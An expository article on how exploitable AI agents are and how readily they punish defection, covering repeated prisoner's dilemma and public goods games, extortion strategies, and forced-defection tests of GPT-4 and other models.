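# Measuring how exploitable AI agents are and how readily they punish defection

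## The games and the two tendencies being measured

AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly need some way to respond to a partner that cheats. An agent that never responds is exploitable, because others can keep profiting at its expense, but one that responds too harshly can turn a single bad exchange into a lasting conflict. Researchers try to measure both tendencies, mostly by placing agents in simple games with known payoffs and recording what they do after another player acts selfishly. In recent work, the players are usually LLM agents, meaning large language models that choose actions in a game or task, typically from a new prompt each turn.

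Suppose two manufacturers each use a purchasing agent, and every month the agents trade surplus bearings for surplus motors. For six months both sides deliver what they promised. In the seventh month, a third of the motors are missing. The agent that sent the bearings can carry on as before, send a short shipment in return, stop trading, or spend money on a formal complaint. It has to choose without knowing whether the other agent cheated or a warehouse miscounted.

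Companies are starting to hand dealings of this kind to AI agents. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in its San Francisco office, agents represented both the buyers and the sellers. Such agents have different principals (the people or firms they act for), so one agent's gain can be another principal's loss, and the losing principal may not notice. Some of the office traders were represented by a weaker model without knowing it. The stronger model got $3.64 more on average for the same item, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, yet the two groups of traders rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7.

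In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. Half were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to make sure everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that the cooperative half accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, though the choice of model affected an agent's score about six times as much as the instructions did. Clubic also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on negotiation norms for its agents. One question is how wary an agent should be of the AI it is negotiating with, without becoming paranoid.

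### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The parts trade is a social dilemma: each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard model of one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (ship the full order) or defect (ship short). With the usual payoffs, and the row player's points first, the game looks like this:

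| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. The exact payoffs matter less than their order. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the temptation *T* (5) must exceed the reward *R* (3), which must exceed the punishment *P* (1), which must exceed the sucker's payoff *S* (0). Theorists often add that *R* must be at least the average of *T* and *S*, which is 2.5 here, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

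Players can't retaliate in a single-round game, so tests of exploitability and punishment mostly use the repeated game. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it. Defecting in the round before then won't change what happens in the last round, so it goes unpunished too, and the same argument extends back to the first round. To avoid this, theorists usually let the game continue after each round with some probability *p*.

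A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for choosing each move from the history so far. Five of them come up constantly:

- *Always cooperate* ships the full order no matter what has happened.
- *Always defect* ships short every time.
- *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
- *Generous tit for tat* does the same, except that it lets a fraction of defections pass.
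- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects forever.

Tit for tat became famous after winning the first two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod held around 1980, for which he invited game theorists to submit programs. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, resumes cooperation as soon as the other player does, and is easy for opponents to understand.

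A rule deters defection if other players expect enough punishment to make defecting unprofitable. Suppose a player defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates again. It gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. Tit for tat therefore deters this defection only if *p* is at least 2/3. Against grim trigger, a player who defects loses 2 points in every later round, so *p* only needs to be at least 1/2. Grim trigger, the harsher rule, can therefore deter defection in relationships that are likely to be shorter.

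Forgiveness works in the opposite direction. If generous tit for tat overlooks a defection with probability *q*, then in a long game the expected loss from one cheat shrinks to 3(1 − *q*), and cheating starts to pay once *q* passes one third. A player who defects in every round averages 1 + 4*q*, which beats the 3 points from cooperation only when *q* is above one half. The limit on generosity is the smaller of the two numbers, and Per Molander's formula from 1985 expresses it for any payoffs:

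$$q = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists generous tit for tat's forgiveness rate as 25% for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But the formula gives 33%, so a rule that forgives 25% of defections is slightly below the limit.

Forgiving is useful because players make mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and they keep taking turns defecting. Any fixed error rate below one half, however small, lowers the average payoff in a long game from 3 points a round to 2.25, which is what two players choosing at random would get.

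The table below shows the results over ten rounds. In the middle columns, each strategy plays an opponent that always defects. In the last column, each strategy plays a copy of itself, and one of the two defects by accident in round three. Without the accident, two copies of any strategy except always defect would earn a combined 60 points. The figures for generous tit for tat are averages, with a quarter of defections forgiven.

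| Strategy | Own points against always defect | Opponent's points | Joint points of two copies after one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 50 | 59 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 14 | 52 |
| Generous tit for tat | 6.75 | 23 | 56.4 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 14 | 34 |

It is hard to resist exploitation without losing the gains from cooperation. Always defecting is safe, since no opponent can push the agent below 1 point a round, but two agents that always defect never get those gains. Always cooperating loses only 1 point to an accidental defection, but it gives an exploiter 50 points, compared with 30 if the exploiter had cooperated. Grim trigger holds the exploiter to 14 points but loses 26 of 60 points after one mistake. Generous tit for tat falls between these extremes, and how generous it should be depends on how often errors happen and who else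 is playing, neither of which an agent usually knows.

### The public goods game

In a group there is the further matter of who should do the punishing. The standard model here is the public goods game. Each of *N* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Player *i* ends the round with

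$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this game with seven LLM agents, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. Each agent then ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free rider among six full contributors ends with about 47.4 tokens, while the contributors end with about 27.4 each.

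Agents in this experiment could also join an institution whose members had another 20 tokens a round for rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. The free rider in the example is 15.4 tokens better off than it would have been by contributing, so the others must spend six tokens to make free riding unprofitable, or one each if they split it equally. Each contributor has an incentive to let the other five do the punishing, but if one holds back, the free rider loses only 15 tokens and still comes out slightly ahead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because enforcing cooperation is itself a contribution that an agent can leave to others.

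The two games remain the usual starting point for testing language models. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents, includes both, along with the traveler's dilemma and the trust game.

### Exploitability and punishment disposition

Exploitability is how much others can profit at an agent's expense. It covers two quantities, what the exploiter gains and what the agent loses, which game theorists define separately because they can differ. A punishment disposition is how likely an agent is to reduce a defector's payoff, by how much, for how long, and how much of its own payoff it gives up to do so. Tit for tat and grim trigger are equally likely to punish a first defection, and their punishments have the same effect on payoffs in the next round. They differ in how long they punish, which accounts for the 18-point difference between them in the last column of the table.

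The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, based on a workshop the foundation held in 2025, sorts the traits that might predict how agents get on with one another into five clusters. Its entry on exploitability covers both tendencies, including how easily other agents can exploit an agent and whether that agent protects itself or will "impose costs on exploiters". Sanctioning others to uphold a norm has its own entry in a different cluster, and spite appears in a third. Keeping these traits separate seems right, because an agent can be hard to exploit without punishing anyone, by walking away or always defecting, and an agent that punishes fiercely may still be easy to exploit if it does not notice being cheated. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later paper on the same approach, distinguishes properties that researchers can observe in an isolated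 agent from those that appear only in relation to others. Both tendencies seem to be relational, so a result depends partly on which opponents the tester chose.

*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. The distinction matters for interpreting test results. An agent that keeps shipping full orders to a partner that ships short may have noticed the pattern and chosen to be patient, or it may have failed to notice, and it gets the same score either way. Better record-keeping would change its behaviour only in the second case. The foundation also warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates with everyone unconditionally. It counts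 punitiveness among the propensities that can support cooperation in one setting and provoke conflict in another.

Agents can also punish either by withdrawing cooperation or by imposing a costly sanction, a separate move in which they pay to reduce another agent's payoff. The prisoner's dilemma allows only withdrawal, which also earns an agent more against a steady defector (1 point instead of 0). An observer who sees an agent defect after a defection therefore cannot tell whether it meant to punish or only to stop losing points. A costly sanction removes much of that ambiguity because the agent gives something up to impose it. It can also target a single player. In the seven-player game, a contributor who withholds 20 tokens in protest takes about 4.6 from every other player, whether or not they contributed, but could instead spend a few tokens to sanction only the free rider. In the parts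 trade, sending fewer bearings is withdrawal, and paying for a formal complaint is a costly sanction.

An agent's motive for punishing is harder to observe than either tendency. An agent that punishes to deter wants the other side to behave better, so it has no reason to punish when punishment can't achieve that. Spite is wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts vengefulness as one form of spite, in which the agent values harm to those it believes have wronged it, whatever the harm achieves. The research group does not want agents that never punish, and it concedes that reducing spite could make an agent more exploitable. In most rounds of most games, a deterrent punisher and a vengeful one make the same moves. They should act differently when punishment can't influence later behavior, for instance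 in a final round that both players know is final and nobody else will hear about. If an agent still accepts a lower payoff to punish in that round, deterrence doesn't explain its choice, but it may have misunderstood the game or be upholding a norm rather than acting out of vengefulness.

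## What game theory says can be measured

Game theorists define exploitability by holding the agent's strategy fixed and letting the opponent play anything it likes. Write $\sigma$ for the agent's strategy, $\tau$ for the opponent's, and $u_A(\sigma,\tau)$ and $u_O(\sigma,\tau)$ for what the agent and the opponent earn per round, averaged over a long game. The deviation gain is what the opponent earns with its best selfish strategy, minus what it would earn by always cooperating (written $C$):

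$$G(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}u_O(\sigma,\tau)-u_O(\sigma,C)$$

A strategy that reaches this maximum is a best response to $\sigma$. The exploitation loss concerns the agent's own points. It is the gap between the agent's security value $v_A$, the most it could have guaranteed itself, and the least it can end up with:

$$L(\sigma)=v_A-\min_{\tau}u_A(\sigma,\tau),\qquad v_A=\max_{\sigma'}\min_{\tau}u_A(\sigma',\tau)$$

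In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round. This is the security value, because no strategy can earn more than 1 a round against an opponent that always defects. An agent that always cooperates has a deviation gain of 2, because its opponent gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. It has an exploitation loss of 1, because it gets 0 when the opponent defects instead of the security value of 1.

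The deviation gain assumes a greedy opponent that maximizes its own payoff, whereas the exploitation loss assumes a hostile opponent that minimizes the agent's payoff, even if the opponent earns fewer points by doing so.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so a player who maximizes its own winnings also maximizes its opponent's losses. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point at stake in each round. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round. The agent loses the same 0.25, when it could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by playing each option a third of the time.

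The same holds in general. Nobody can cooperate in a zero-sum game, so the natural baseline for the opponent is what it would get if both sides played optimally. If that outcome is worth $v$ to the agent, it is worth $-v$ to the opponent, and because $u_O=-u_A$,

$$\max_{\tau}u_O(\sigma,\tau)-(-v)=v-\min_{\tau}u_A(\sigma,\tau)$$

The left side is the opponent's gain and the right side is the agent's loss.

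Exploitability got its standard meaning in two-player zero-sum games, mostly from research on poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far each player's payoff falls below the game's value when the opponent plays a best response. It adds the two shortfalls to get NashConv, then divides by the number of players. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) also expresses exploitability through these shortfalls. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) instead adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. The total is the same because the players' current payoffs cancel when added.

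An agent's results against ordinary opponents, even good ones, can hide most of its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues used a common reinforcement learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to a strong opponent. A perfect exploiter would have won about 2.39 points a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than it could win against an agent playing at random.

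However, a worst-case measure doesn't reflect how hard the worst case is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is, by this measure, exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training an exploiter needs. In large games they have to train one anyway, because an exact best response is infeasible to compute. Two-player no-limit poker, for example, has around $10^{160}$ decision points.

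### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibrium

Greedy and hostile opponents behave differently in a social dilemma, so the two measures can give different results. The table shows both, in points per round over a very long prisoner's dilemma without errors.

| Agent's strategy | Opponent's best response | Deviation gain | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 2 | 1 |
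| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 25% | Cooperate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 40% | Alternate defecting and cooperating | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | 0 | 0 |

The version of generous tit for tat that forgives 25% of defections gives a greedy opponent no reason to cheat. A hostile opponent can hold it to 0.75 points a round by always defecting, but that opponent then earns 2 points a round instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. Someone deploying an agent among profit-seeking partners can probably accept this loss, but might not want to if they expect sabotage.

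An agent that always defects is the reverse case. No partner can push its payoff below its security value, yet its deviation gain is 1, because a partner gets 1 point by defecting against it and 0 by cooperating. It would be odd to call this exploitation, since the partner is protecting itself. Interpreting a positive deviation gain therefore also requires checking which player loses points.

The usual measure in game theory avoids this problem by using what a player earns under everyone's current strategies as the baseline. If no player can improve on that by changing its own strategy alone, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) states that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if its exploitability by single players is zero. (The paper also defines a version for coalitions.) Two copies of always defect have zero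 exploitability, and so do two copies of tit for tat in a long enough game, even though each player earns 1 point a round in the first pair and 3 in the second.

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't carry over to social dilemmas, where two copies of the 25% forgiver are in equilibrium with each other but a hostile third party can still push either copy's payoff below its security value.

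### When punishment deters

Long-run averages ignore how much a player cares about later rounds. A discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's points relative to this round's. The round after that counts for $d^2$, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether *d* stands for impatience or for the chance that the game continues makes little mathematical difference. Under the rules of Axelrod's second tournament, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). That implies a *d* of about 0.997.

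The thresholds for the continuation probability *p* therefore apply to *d* as well. Written for any payoffs, they are

$$\text{grim trigger: } d\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12,\qquad \text{tit for tat: } d\ge\frac{T-R}{R-S}=\frac{5-3}{3-0}=\frac23$$

The condition given for tit for tat is the one needed to deter a single defection. Defecting permanently earns the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger, so a *d* of 1/2 is enough to deter permanent defection.

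Tit for tat therefore deters occasional defection less easily than persistent defection. At a *d* of 0.6, an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 7.81 discounted points against tit for tat, while one that always cooperates earns $3/(1-0.6)=7.5$. At a *d* of 0.7, an opponent gains nothing by deviating from constant cooperation. An agent's exploitability therefore depends on the expected length of the relationship as well as on its strategy.

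If generous tit for tat forgives with probability *g*, the expected cost of a single defection is $3d(1-g)$, and deterrence requires

$$d(1-g)\ \ge\ \frac23,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g\ \le\ 1-\frac{2}{3d}$$

When *d* is 0.9, the agent can forgive at most about 26% of defections. The limit falls to 11% at 0.75 and to zero at 2/3. As *d* approaches 1, the limit approaches one third, which is Molander's figure for these payoffs.

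Each part of the condition corresponds to something a tester could measure. The chance of punishment is $1-g$, its size is the 3 points, and *d* reflects how long it takes to arrive. An agent that plays tit for tat but reacts one round late, perhaps because it checks deliveries against a monthly invoice, punishes two rounds after the defection. The condition then requires $d^2$ to be at least 2/3, so *d* must be at least about 0.82.

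Harsher punishment doesn't always deter more. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a prisoner's dilemma with penalties to minimize: 0 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for a lone cooperator. If that game is open-ended, a single defection against tit for tat stops being advantageous once *d* reaches 1/4, and permanent defection does once *d* reaches 1/3. Tit for tat and grim trigger therefore both deter defection from 1/3 upward, and grim trigger's extra severity adds no deterrence.

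### The folk theorem and credible threats

Punishment can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a well-known version of the folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For two players, it implies that any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their security value can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, as long as the players are patient enough.

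*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the folk theorem to players who see only noisy signs of what the others did, as when a short delivery might be a miscount. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of public outcomes, which roughly means that the group must be able to work out whom to punish.

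*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that in most of these equilibria one player gets more than the other. Suppose the bearings agent ships in full every month, the motors agent ships short every second month, and both will defect forever if either breaks this pattern. The bearings agent averages 1.5 points a month and the motors agent averages 4. Neither gains by deviating, since even 1.5 points is more than the 1 point each would get under permanent defection.

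The standard equilibrium measure is therefore zero, and the bearings agent still earns more than its security value. But if the agent would also have accepted full shipments every month, its partner earns 1 point a round more than it would by cooperating. A cooperative baseline measures this gain, which is a good reason to use one despite the awkward result for always defect.

These arrangements depend on threats, and some threats are not believable. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires that strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Grim trigger meets this requirement when *d* is at least 1/2. Its threat is believable because once both players are defecting forever, neither can do better by cooperating alone.

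Tit for tat generally fails. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have a *d* of 0.9, and one of them defects. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3 points. If it cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating, which is worth 30. Retaliating earns more only when *d* is below 2/3, and at those values tit for tat doesn't deter defection.

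An agent that maximizes its payoff from each point onward might announce that it will retaliate against defection and then not do so. A tester needs to see what the agent does after a defection, because what it said beforehand may not predict its response.

### A known last round

In theory, players can't credibly threaten to punish defection if they know which round is last. Reasoning backward from that round leaves mutual defection in every round as the only subgame-perfect outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same reasoning applies when players don't know the exact number of rounds but share knowledge of an upper limit on it.

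In the early 1950s, John Nash commented on an experiment in which two people played the game a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length, described grim trigger as an equilibrium of games of indefinite length, and suggested that people can't reason backward through a hundred moves.

In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. One explanation theorists have offered is that cooperating until near the end can be rational for both players if each thinks the other might be playing tit for tat. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that small doubts about how the other player will play can support almost any outcome in a long finite game, as long as nobody falls below their security value.

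Even when cooperation doesn't fully collapse, players may have too little time left to punish a defector. Mukobi and colleagues analyzed a simplified war game in which players earn points by disbanding their armies and retaliate against anyone who attacks. Disarming together can be an equilibrium in any year except two years before the end. A player who attacks then can sometimes seize enough territory to profit before the others can respond.

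Researchers often tell LLM agents how many rounds a game will last. Han and colleagues, for example, told their agents that the game would last ten rounds. If an agent doesn't retaliate in round nine or ten, it may be easy to exploit, or it may have worked out that retaliating so late would achieve little. Axelrod avoided this problem in his second tournament by hiding the match lengths from the players.

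### Extortion

An agent might seem safe if it learns what works best against each partner and does that. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way to exploit such an agent. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied strategies that look only at the previous round and cooperate with a set probability after each of its four possible outcomes. They showed that some of these strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy forces this one:

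$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1)$$

Here $s_X$ is the extorter's average score, $s_Y$ is the opponent's, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. When $\chi = 3$, the extorter's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does.

One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extorter defects in 4 of every 11 rounds on average. The opponent then averages 21/11 (about 1.91) points per round and the extorter 41/11 (about 3.73).

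The opponent can't improve on 1.91. Because the two scores are linked, anything the opponent does to lower the extorter's score also lowers its own, and if it always defects, both end up with 1 point. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent either. In their numerical experiments, an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps that raised its own score ended up cooperating fully every time, which gave the extorter the largest possible share.

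Such a learner is hard to hold to a low score, since it can learn to get at least 1 point a round against any fixed strategy. But an extorter with a factor of 3 still scores 0.73 points a round more against the learner than it would from mutual cooperation. The learner is exploitable because it adapts to the other player, even though it responds well to everything it observes.

As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while the opponent's score falls toward 1, leaving the opponent almost no reason to cooperate. When the factor is 1, the relation is fair, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

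An opponent that realizes it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. With a factor of 3, complete refusal lowers the opponent's score by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extorter notices and can change its strategy. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", the opponent does best to give in.

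Experiments with people seem to fit this account. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extorting or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully even though they lost points by refusing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. A likely reason is that people have less hope of changing a program's behavior.

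### Whether extortion lasts

Extorters do badly against each other, since each holds the other to 1 point. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated populations in which players copy others who score well. As extorters spread, they meet each other more often and lose their advantage. With the parameters used, selection favored extorters only in populations of about ten or fewer.

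Extorters could still help cooperation get started. They score as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then replace them.

The result changes when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extorters then don't have to play each other. In these simulations, the population that adapted more slowly learned to extort the faster one, and in one case it took more than 90% of the surplus on average. A company's agent with a fixed policy could have a similar advantage over customers' agents that constantly adjust to it.

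Within a single population, generosity does better than extortion. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous zero-determinant strategies, in which a player bears the larger share of the loss when the two players fall short of full cooperation. Simulated populations of 100 that began with extortion evolved toward these strategies. When the simulations allowed every strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

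The robust strategies still punish defection. In a large population, other strategies can take over unless the opponent's shortfall is at least about half of the generous player's. A generous player doesn't deter defection if the opponent loses nothing by defecting.

These results are about which strategies spread by copying. They suggest that extortion is unlikely to become common where successful strategies are copied freely within one large group. But an agent that a company trains and deploys doesn't have to spread by copying, and an extorter could still exploit a particular agent.

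### Identical records in self-play

Many tests of LLM agents use self-play, in which an agent plays a copy of itself. This is a poor way to measure exploitability or punishment. The table shows the moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) of three very different strategies over ten error-free rounds, first against a copy and then against a partner that defects only in round three.

| Agent's strategy | Moves against a copy | Moves after one defection by the partner |
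|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC |
| Tit for tat | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDCCCCCC |
| Grim trigger | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDDDDDDD |

In self-play, all three cooperate 100% of the time and earn 30 points, although they treat a defector very differently. Any strategy that is never the first to defect gets the same result, so a high cooperation rate in self-play could come from an agent that anyone can exploit or from one that would permanently stop cooperating after a single mistaken defection.

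Replacing the copy with a well-behaved partner doesn't help. Playing against tit for tat doesn't distinguish between strategies that never defect first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because tit for tat never gives them a defection to react to.

Even a record that includes some defection may not identify an agent's strategy. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five commercial models played against itself, with some agents instructed to be selfish. They compared each agent's moves with four standard rules, including always cooperate and tit for tat. Often several rules fit the same ten moves equally well, and sometimes none fit, so they report only which rule an agent's play resembles and don't claim to have identified its strategy.

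Someone therefore has to defect on purpose. A tournament player who does this risks a lower score, because a single defection permanently ends cooperation with an opponent playing grim trigger. Li, who designed one winning tournament entry, decided against probing that way and had it open with six rounds of tit for tat. A tester doesn't care about the score, so they can defect freely.

The tester needs many trials if the agent's responses are partly random. An agent that forgives a quarter of defections will look like an unconditional cooperator in a quarter of single-defection tests. Estimating its forgiveness rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes almost 290 independent trials. That precision can matter, because when *d* is 0.9, an agent that forgives 20% of defections deters cheating but one that forgives 30% does not.

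The pattern of defection also affects what a test measures. A single defection followed by cooperation shows how long the agent punishes, and constant defection shows how far a hostile partner can lower its payoff. Neither is sure to reveal the deviation gain. Against the agent that forgives 40% of defections, an opponent earns 3 points a round by always cooperating, 2.6 by always defecting, and 3.1 by alternating between the two. A tester who tried only constant defection would wrongly conclude that defecting gains nothing.

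## Repeated games against scripted opponents and in tournaments

Researchers usually test how an agent responds to defection by pairing it with a scripted opponent, which follows a fixed, known rule. They choose when the opponent defects, so they can compare the agent's next moves with what tit for tat or grim trigger would have done. They also enter LLM agents in tournaments against many such opponents.

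### The forced-defection test

A tester first chooses the payoffs, the horizon (how long the game lasts and how much the agent knows about its length) and the error rate (the chance that a player's move is switched to its opposite). These choices affect what the results mean, because a known last round gives the agent less reason to punish defection and frequent errors give it more reason to forgive.

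The next step is to disguise the game. Language models have seen many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma in training, so a model that recognizes the game might give the textbook answer instead of doing what it would do in a real trade. Testers often leave out the game's name and use neutral labels for the two moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used pairs of letters such as J and F and shuffled the order of the options. These disguises are only partly effective, because a capable model can probably still recognize the game from its payoffs.

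In each round, the agent gets a prompt with the rules, the moves so far and a request for its next move. Some testers also check that the agent understands the prompt. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, asked their models about the lowest possible payoff, the moves in particular rounds and the players' total points. Llama 2 struggled with the totals until the researchers added them to the prompt.

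The tester then runs the agent against several scripted opponents: one that defects once or twice, one that always defects, and one that always cooperates. The last shows whether the agent defects without provocation.

In this invented example, an agent plays 12 rounds against each of two scripted opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| | Opponent's moves | Agent's moves |
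|---|---|---|
| Game 1: two forced defections | CCCDCCCCCDCC | CCCCDDCCCCCC |
| Game 2: constant defection | DDDDDDDDDDDD | CCDDDDCDDDDD |

The basic measure is how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each game has 12 rounds, but only 11 of the agent's moves count towards this measure because the first round has no previous round.

| Outcome of the previous round | Agent then cooperates, game 1 | Agent then cooperates, game 2 |
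|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7 of 7 | did not occur |
| Agent cooperated, opponent defected | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Agent defected, opponent cooperated | 1 of 2 | did not occur |
| Both defected | did not occur | 1 of 8 |

The retaliation rate is the share of provocations that the agent answers by defecting in the next round. In game 1 it is one half, because the agent punishes the opponent's defection in round 4 and ignores the one in round 10. The punishment starts after one round, the shortest possible delay, and lasts two rounds. The agent returns to cooperation in round 7, after the opponent has cooperated twice.

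The opponent gains 2 points from its first defection but then loses 6 as a result, and it gains another 2 from its second defection without losing any. It therefore finishes with 34 points, when it would have had 36 by cooperating throughout. In game 2, the agent scores 9 points against the constant defector, 3 fewer than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

The row where only the opponent defected shows whether the agent retaliates. The row where only the agent defected shows whether it stops retaliating once the opponent cooperates again, and only this row can distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger.

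### GPT-4 and other early models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues used an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The players knew the game would last ten rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 8 points, mutual defection paid each 5, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got nothing. An agent could therefore guarantee itself 50 points by always defecting. The table shows the results for five models, and its last column is calculated from that 50-point guarantee.

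| Model | Defections against the one-time defector | Own points in that game | Points against a constant defector | Points lost to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 90 | 45 | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 8 | 88 | 40 | 10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 30 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 72 | 0 | 50 |

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, when its partner defected, and then defected in every later round, even though the partner never defected again. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving. Two of the older models never retaliated, and they scored zero against an opponent that always defected.

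GPT-4's response also earned it more points than cooperating would have, because defecting against a partner that cooperates unconditionally earns 10 points a round and cooperating earns only 8. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. But maximizing points can't explain all of its behavior, which looks more like grim trigger. It cooperated in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, earning 80 points when defecting would have earned 100.

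The design may have made GPT-4 look harsher than it would be with an established partner, because the defection came before the two players had ever cooperated. GPT-4 also began cooperating again when told that the other player might make mistakes.

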